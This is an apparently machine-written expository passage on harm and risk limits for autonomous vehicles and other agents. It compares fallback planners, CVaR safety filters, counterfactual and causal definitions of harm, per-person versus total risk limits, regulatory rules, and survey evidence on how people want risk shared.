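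Squaring the excess removes this advantage, because a small excess then adds almost no penalty. At a limit of 0.03%, the optimal excess is 102,500/(2K), which is positive however large K is, so the vehicle always breaks the limit slightly, even though it could meet it.

Geisslinger and colleagues' planner samples many trajectories, sorts them into four levels of validity and falls back to a lower level only when every higher one is empty. It uses a trajectory above the maximum acceptable risk only if no better one is available. Among valid trajectories, the planner weighs risk against progress and comfort. If none is valid, it chooses by risk alone until valid trajectories are available again.

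The vehicle therefore always has a plan, but the limit no longer bounds that plan's risk. The planner considers progress only when the estimated risk is within the limit, so a tiny change in the estimate can change the vehicle's behaviour abruptly. The planner also compares only the trajectories it has sampled, so a finer sample might have contained one that met the limit.

Priority orderings extend this to several rules. Wongpiromsarn measures each violation by how far the risk exceeds that rule's threshold. One plan is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a more important rule. In the pedestrian example, avoiding collisions comes before keeping to the lane, which comes before traffic flow and comfort. If a 0.1% chance of a collision is acceptable, the vehicle keeps its speed. If not, it moves one metre sideways when the lane rule allows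 that much deviation, and otherwise brakes to a standstill.

If the vehicle can neither stop in time nor move sideways, both remaining plans break the most important rule. The risk measure then determines the choice, because the ranking of rules does not settle it. Wongpiromsarn measures the severity of a collision by the square of the impact speed.

| Plan | Chance of collision | Severity if it happens | Expected severity |
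|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 |

If the vehicle minimizes expected severity, it keeps its speed. A chance constraint in this framework limits VaR, and for a permitted chance below 0.1%, the VaR is 225 for keeping speed and 175 for slowing. The vehicle therefore slows down, which makes it ten times as likely to hit somebody. A designer who wants the lowest possible chance of harm when no policy can meet the limit has to specify that explicitly.

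Rules based only on whether a crash happens can also lead to more severe crashes. Goodall discusses a proposed vehicle that would prioritize avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then objects. Facing a likely crash with another vehicle, it might accelerate for a 1% chance of escaping, even if braking would make the crash much milder.

### Switching to a more cautious controller

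*Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed, 2025) describes a controller meant to act before the vehicle runs out of safe options. A filter adjusts each driving command so that the vehicle doesn't approach a pedestrian too quickly. The usual filter treats the measured positions as exact and can relax its requirement at a penalty. A more cautious filter considers many possible positions and limits the CVaR of the safety shortfall.

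A monitor counts "bad" steps, in which the command leaves less than a chosen safety margin. In the main experiments, it allows one bad step in any five. If the shortfall in that step is at most 3.8 times the margin, the four good steps make up for it, and a vehicle that starts the five steps at a safe distance also ends them at one. The "quality" version switches to the cautious filter as soon as the allowance runs out, while the "feasibility" version also waits for the solver to report that the usual filter's problem is infeasible.

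The hardest test had three pedestrians, whose positions the vehicle knew only to within 5 metres in each direction. Chang and colleagues ran it 300 times and counted a run as successful if the vehicle always stayed more than 2.8 metres from every pedestrian. The distances and computing times are averages over successful runs.

| Controller | Successful runs | Closest distance (m) | Deviation from route (m) | Computing time per step (ms) |
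|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual filter only | 67% | 6.3 | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| Strict CVaR filter only | 98% | 11.3 | 4.2 | 56.2 |
| Switching on feasibility | 94% | 7.1 | 3.2 | 24.2 |
| Switching on quality | 96% | 8.3 | 3.6 | 25.7 |

Switching gave most of the safety of the strict filter in less than half the computing time, with smaller detours. In a further comparison across the pedestrian scenarios, the cautious filter was active in only about 1% to 3% of steps, but there were more failures: 12 to 18 in 300 runs, compared with about six for the strict filter, all far above a rate of 0.1%.

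Switching also didn't make the problem feasible more often. The solver reported infeasibility in about 16% of steps with switching and 15% with the strict filter. Some of these reports may mean only that the solver failed to finish its calculation, since at 20 to 50 decisions per second the vehicle can't always distinguish that from true infeasibility. Chang and colleagues also state that changing controllers does not guarantee recovery if the vehicle is already too close and no possible command can restore the distance.

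Harm done under a fallback still counts towards any limit that covers all runs. Suppose a vehicle has a 0.05% chance of injuring somebody in a normal run and a 10% chance in a run where it uses its fallback. If it needs the fallback once in 1,000 runs, the overall risk is about 0.06%, which meets a limit of 0.1%. At once in 100 runs, the overall risk rises to about 0.15%, which exceeds the limit. A designer who tested only normal runs would report 0.05% in both cases.

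## Which harms the limit counts, and for whom

Whether a policy meets a harm limit depends on what the designer counts as harm. Counting injuries is enough when a vehicle knocks down a cyclist who would otherwise have been unhurt. What to count is less clear when people were already in danger, or when they react to what the agent does. A total also doesn't show which people are harmed.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

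*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% survive, but doctors prefer treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have recovered without it, whereas treatment 2 does. If a fatal reaction to treatment 2 is independent of a patient's chance of recovering unaided, such deaths occur in 50% × 20% = 10% of all patients.

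Richens and colleagues define harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a default action ā, here no treatment. If the agent takes action a and the outcome is y, the harm is

h(a, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, y) × max(0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y)).

U is the affected person's utility, here 1 for survival and 0 for death, and the sum runs over every outcome y* that the default might have produced. The maximum keeps only the cases in which the person would have been better off. The benefit b is the same formula with the two utilities swapped, and the averages satisfy

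E[U | a] − E[U | ā] = E[b] − E[h].

For treatment 1 this is 0.3 − 0, and for treatment 2 it is 0.4 − 0.1, so an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them. Richens and colleagues instead subtract λh from the utility, where λ sets how strongly the agent avoids harm. The patients are the agent's users, not third parties, but the formula works the same way for a pedestrian.

The difference can matter in practice. Richens and colleagues applied the formula to a published model of how patients respond to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic. Compared with the dose that gave the largest average improvement, a lower dose reduced expected harm by 90% and average improvement by only 2%.

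No trial can measure counterfactual harm directly, because nobody both takes a drug and goes without it. The harm of treatment 2 could be zero, if everyone it kills would have died anyway, or 20%, if they would all have recovered without it, and survival rates alone can't show which is right. A limit on counterfactual harm therefore needs a causal model, and an error in that model can be as serious as an error in the estimated chance of injury.

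### Alice's investment

A second example from Richens and colleagues shows the difference between avoiding harm and avoiding risk. Alice invests $80 and expects a normally distributed return with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any factor K up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80.

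One version of the assistant maximises the mean of Alice's return minus λ times its variance. This is a mean-variance rule, not CVaR, and the return belongs to the user. The options score as follows:

- Multiplying by K scores 100K − 10,000λK². The best K is 1/(200λ), which scores 1/(4λ), as long as K stays below 20.
- The clever trade scores 110 − 10,000λ.
- Cancelling scores 80.

The assistant never chooses the trade, whatever the value of λ, although the trade would leave Alice $10 richer in every case. Richens and colleagues write that the assistant will reduce or even cancel the investment, but by their algebra it multiplies the stake by at least 1.6 when λ is below 0.003125 and cancels the investment when λ is above that. Cancelling leaves Alice worse off in the 58% of cases where she would have earned more than $80, and the expected harm is about $51.

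An assistant that maximises the CVaR of Alice's return doesn't make the trade. It cancels at tail levels below about 40% and multiplies the stake by 20 above that. An assistant that penalises counterfactual harm, with leaving the investment alone as the default, makes the trade only if it weights each dollar of harm at about 12 dollars or more. With a lower weight, it also multiplies the stake by 20.

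### Objectives that use only outcomes

Richens and colleagues call an objective *factual* if it scores a run by the action, the circumstances and the outcome, but not by what would have happened otherwise. Ordinary reward functions are factual. They prove that for any factual objective, there is some change in how actions produce outcomes after which maximising the objective can lead to needless harm, meaning that another action offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. This holds even if the agent retrains after the change.

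For example, suppose a designer deducts extra points for deaths after treatment 2, so that the agent chooses treatment 1. Then the disease or the drugs change, and treatment 1 now kills 20% of patients and cures the rest, while treatment 2 works as treatment 1 used to. Both survival rates are still 80%, so the agent still chooses treatment 1, which is now the harmful one. Neither a limit on the probability of death nor CVaR would help, because both depend only on how often each outcome follows each action.

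The theorem assumes a single decision with a default action and at least two alternatives, and no hidden factor that influences both the action and the outcome. It also assumes that the person's utility depends on the outcome enough that no action is better than another whatever the outcome. The theorem proves that a damaging change exists, but not that it is likely. It keeps the objective fixed, whereas a designer who noticed the change could revise the deductions. It also relies on Richens and colleagues' definition of harm, which is disputed.

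### Harm measured from a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default *utility*, a level of well-being that the person can reasonably expect. An action harms somebody if it meets two conditions:

1. The outcome is worse for that person than the default utility.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

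Beckers and colleagues use a test of causation that can hold some facts fixed while the action changes. In their example, an automated car on a highway is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle. The driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him slightly. Doing nothing would have injured him more. The car still harms Bob under their definition because, if we hold fixed that it never hit the stationary vehicle, he would have been unhurt had it not steered into the fence. They do not count this as *strict* harm, because the alternative was worse. Bob disagrees because he thinks he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If the model includes that option and he is right, the harm is strict.

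Holding facts fixed also solves a problem with simple comparisons. Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian whom a second robot would have hit a moment later. The pedestrian would have been just as badly hurt without the first robot, so the formula above gives zero harm. Richens and colleagues use a variant that leaves out the first robot's effect on the second. A fleet operator would need one of these corrections, because otherwise the presence of each dangerous robot could keep the other's harm from being counted.

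Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, measure the amount of harm as

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)),

where d is the default utility, u(o) the utility of the actual outcome and u(o′) that of the better outcome. If several alternatives qualify, the largest difference counts. For the two treatments, with survival as the default, the result is quite different from that of Richens and colleagues. The table assumes that the effects of the treatments are independent, and the 46% applies the same reasoning to untreated patients.

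| What counts as harm | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | No treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every death | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Death of somebody who would have lived untreated | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Death caused by the choice, with survival as the default | 16% | 20% | 46% |

The figure is 16% because treatment 2 would have saved four-fifths of the patients who die after treatment 1. With a limit of 5%, the doctor may use treatment 1 or do nothing under the middle definition, but may not choose any option under the other two.

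Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Minimising harm would then favour doing nothing over treatment 2, although 50% of patients would die instead of 20%. Richens and colleagues reply that the default depends on the question. For a negligent doctor, the right comparison is with standard care. They also object that the 16% figure counts treatment 1 as harmful whenever it was not the best choice for an individual, which no doctor could have known in advance.

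They also give a case in which holding facts fixed seems to put the blame on the wrong person. An officer doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a different sharpshooter would have killed the soldier. The soldier dies either way, but the officer counts as harming him if we hold fixed the fact that the other sharpshooter didn't fire.

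The definitions of harm agree for most bystanders, because a pedestrian would have been safe if the robot had stayed at the depot. The definitions differ when the person was already in danger or the agent had a duty to help.

### Choosing a convenient baseline

An action causes no counterfactual harm when it is itself the default, so a designer can make any limit feasible by choosing a default that the agent can always carry out. The vehicle beside the lorry couldn't meet a limit of 0.005% even by stopping. If stopping is the default, it causes no counterfactual harm and meets a limit of zero, even though just as many cyclists get hurt.

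Safety comparisons with human drivers have a similar weakness, which Koopman and Widen (2024) call a "risk subsidy" in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*. Suppose the average car on the road has 100 crashes over some distance, and a new car with automatic emergency braking has 80 when a person drives it and 90 when its computer does. With the computer driving, the new car has 10 fewer crashes than the average car but 10 more than it would with a person driving. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis by Goodall in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with the feature on than off, after adjustment.

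Another option is to compare outcomes with the situation before the agent acted. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) reward a learning agent partly according to how well others can expect to do after it has finished. In one version, the agent loses reward if it leaves them worse off than at the start but gains nothing for leaving them better off. This comparison needs no model of what would have happened otherwise, but it penalizes the agent for losses that would have occurred anyway, as counting every death does with the two treatments.

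### When pedestrians misread the brakes

In Wongpiromsarn's example from the previous section, a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second can draw a pedestrian into the road by slowing down. The example has four kinds of situation:

| Pedestrians | Probability | Does anyone step into the road? |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the pavement | 98% | No |
| Inattentive or stumbling | 0.1% | Yes, whatever the vehicle does |
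| Read any slowing as giving way | 0.9% | Only if the vehicle slows |
| Read only strong braking as giving way | 1% | Only if it brakes harder than 3 m/s² |

Compared with keeping the same speed, braking gently raises the chance of a collision from 0.1% to 1% but lowers its severity from 225 to 175. A limit of 0.1% therefore forbids gentle braking, which many drivers would consider the careful choice. It permits keeping the same speed, which is exactly at the limit, as well as braking hard to a standstill and moving one metre out of the lane.

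A planner that ignored the pedestrians' reactions would count only those who step into the road whatever the vehicle does. It would estimate the same 0.1% risk for gentle braking as for keeping speed, but a milder impact if the vehicle brakes. The vehicle would then brake gently and hit someone ten times as often as the limit allows.

When counterfactual harm is measured against a default of keeping speed, gentle braking harms the 0.9% who would otherwise have stayed on the pavement, for an expected harm of 0.009 × 175 = 1.575. It also makes the collision milder for the 0.1% who would have stepped out anyway, a benefit of 0.001 × 50 = 0.05. Keeping speed causes no counterfactual harm, but the vehicle still hits somebody once in 1,000 encounters, so the designer would also need to limit collisions.

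Whether hard braking meets the limit depends on a stopping distance with no margin. The pedestrians are 25 metres ahead, and the vehicle needs exactly 25 metres to stop when braking at 4.5 m/s². Strong braking leads both groups who read it as giving way to step out, so somebody steps into the road in 2% of cases. If the brakes responded a tenth of a second late, the vehicle would reach that person at about 3.7 metres per second, and hard braking could exceed the limit by a factor of 20.

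Moving over appears safe partly because the rule covers only collisions with pedestrians. Wongpiromsarn's example draws on a real crash in Romania, in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid a person who had fallen into the road. That collision would not have counted toward a limit on harm to pedestrians.

### One total or a limit for each person

Suppose a delivery robot can follow one of three plans for a year. The short route passes one house, whose only resident faces a 1% chance of injury over the year. The long route passes 100 houses with one resident each, each of whom faces a 0.05% chance. The third plan rotates among ten routes like the short one, so ten residents each face a 0.1% chance.

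| Plan | Highest risk to one person | Expected injuries | Total at most 0.02 | At most 0.1% per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 1% | 0.01 | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Long route | 0.05% | 0.05 | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Ten short routes in turn | 0.1% | 0.01 | Permitted | Permitted |

The limit on the total lets the robot put the entire risk on one resident. If only the short and long routes are available, the limit per person prevents this but makes injuries five times as common. With both limits, the robot uses the rotation if enough similar streets exist. Otherwise, no plan satisfies both limits.

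Minimising the risk to the most endangered person is not a compromise either. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues include a version of their reward based on the agent who would be worst off. Under that rule, the robot takes the long route even when rotation is possible, because the highest risk to any one person is then 0.05% instead of 0.1%, and the number of people at risk doesn't affect the choice.

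Beckers and colleagues propose adding up everybody's harm and imposing a fixed penalty if the average harm to any listed group exceeds the population average by more than a set margin. If the list includes single residents, the long route becomes preferable to the short one only if the penalty is equivalent to more than 0.04 injuries. The designer has to list the groups in advance, so the penalty doesn't protect a group that nobody thought of.

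Beckers and colleagues also discuss a proposal by Heidari and colleagues to weight the probabilities before adding them up, usually giving small ones extra weight. This counts against the long route, where each individual risk is small, and so favours concentrating the danger. Beckers and colleagues point out that people also treat some small risks as zero, especially familiar ones such as driving, so a designer who copied that habit could count the long route as harmless.

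### Risk transfer and the rules for automated driving

Koopman and Widen argue that automated vehicles need to do more than reduce total harm. In one hypothetical case, deaths fall by half, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also quote Goodall's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. They want designers to avoid moving risk onto identifiable groups, particularly vulnerable ones such as cyclists, road workers, children and people with disabilities.

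Official bodies have made similar recommendations. A German ethics commission concluded in 2017 that licensing automated vehicles is justifiable only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. A 2020 European Commission report went further, recommending that no category of road user should face a higher risk than before, even if total harm falls. In Britain, the Law Commission's 2022 report also recommended not shifting risk onto vulnerable groups.

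The binding rules were less specific when Koopman and Widen reviewed them in 2024. The main criterion in the United States and the European Union was the absence of unreasonable risk, and in Britain it was risk "as low as reasonably practicable". Neither criterion sets a value for δ or a rule for dividing risk between people. The European Union required official approval before a vehicle could be sold, while American manufacturers certified their own vehicles and regulators could audit them afterwards.

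A separate limit for each group would also be hard to verify. American roads have about one death per 74 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 220 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. For a group that accounts for 1% of deaths, the distance would be about 22 billion miles. Minor injuries and near misses provide evidence sooner, but they may not predict deaths accurately.

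Koopman and Widen suggest a rule for individual manoeuvres that needs no such statistics. Once a vehicle is reasonably likely to hurt somebody, it may not choose a manoeuvre that would hurt anyone who was not already in danger on its present course. This would keep a vehicle from swerving into a pedestrian to avoid a tree, even if the swerve would save several passengers. They accept that the rule may not minimise total harm. Because the rule takes the present course as its baseline, it also protects people already in the vehicle's path less than those beside that path.

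### What people choose when they share the risk

Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked a representative sample of Germans to position an automated car between two other vehicles. Moving towards one vehicle made a collision with it more likely, and the middle position gave the lowest overall chance of a crash. Any collision would kill everyone in both vehicles. The analysis covers the 1,807 of 4,104 respondents who answered two control questions correctly.

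On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers and towards the one with fewer, accepting more crashes in exchange for less deadly ones. They moved it only about two of 99 steps for each one-point increase in the ratio of passengers. They moved it about as far when they imagined themselves inside the automated car, although leaving the middle raised their own risk. They also gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one passenger.

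These preferences conflict with an equal limit for everyone, because following them would put somebody driving alone in more danger than a family in the next lane. People were also answering a hypothetical question, and may be less generous when they buy a car. Every collision in the survey was fatal, so it doesn't show how much extra room people would give a cyclist because cyclists are easier to injure.

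Participants were very cautious with their own money. On average, they would pay only about 13 euros for a coin toss that paid 100 euros or nothing. But how cautious they were did not predict where they placed the car, so an owner's attitude to financial risk may be a poor guide to how they want a vehicle to treat other people.

### Whose attitude to risk

The philosopher Johanna Thoma asks whose attitude to risk an artificial agent should have when it acts for others. The answer affects what the vehicle beside the lorry should do. Under a 0.1% harm limit, the vehicle that maximised the CVaR of its own return chose to stop, because stopping had a CVaR of 50 and braking had a CVaR of 15. Stopping makes sense for an owner who has one vehicle and would find a crash hard to afford.

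An operator with many vehicles faces much less uncertainty. Over 1,000 independent encounters, the average return from braking has a CVaR of about 89, close to its mean of 91, so the operator should brake even if it is just as averse to bad outcomes. Similarly, a regulator can predict with little uncertainty that in ten million encounters, braking would injure about 5,000 cyclists and stopping about 1,000. The regulator can then weigh the 4,000 extra injuries against the disadvantages of stopping. Caution about unlikely totals hardly affects this decision, which is the argument for risk neutrality across many machines.

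The case for caution is that an individual cyclist doesn't benefit when other cyclists are unharmed. A designer could reflect this by penalizing the CVaR of each cyclist's harm instead of its mean. At the 5% level, this gives a rare injury 20 times as much weight. The vehicle would then stop instead of braking once the penalty per injury exceeded 5,125 points, compared with 102,500 for an agent that is risk-neutral about both return and harm. The designer can still use the mean for the owner's return, because caution about harm to the cyclist doesn't require caution about damage to the vehicle.

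The argument for risk neutrality also depends on the machines failing independently. Koopman and Widen warn that vehicles with the same software can fail together, for example after a faulty update. Suppose crashes happen on only 2% of days, and every vehicle that brakes on those days crashes. The fleet's average return then has the same distribution as a single vehicle's, and its CVaR falls from 89 back to 15.
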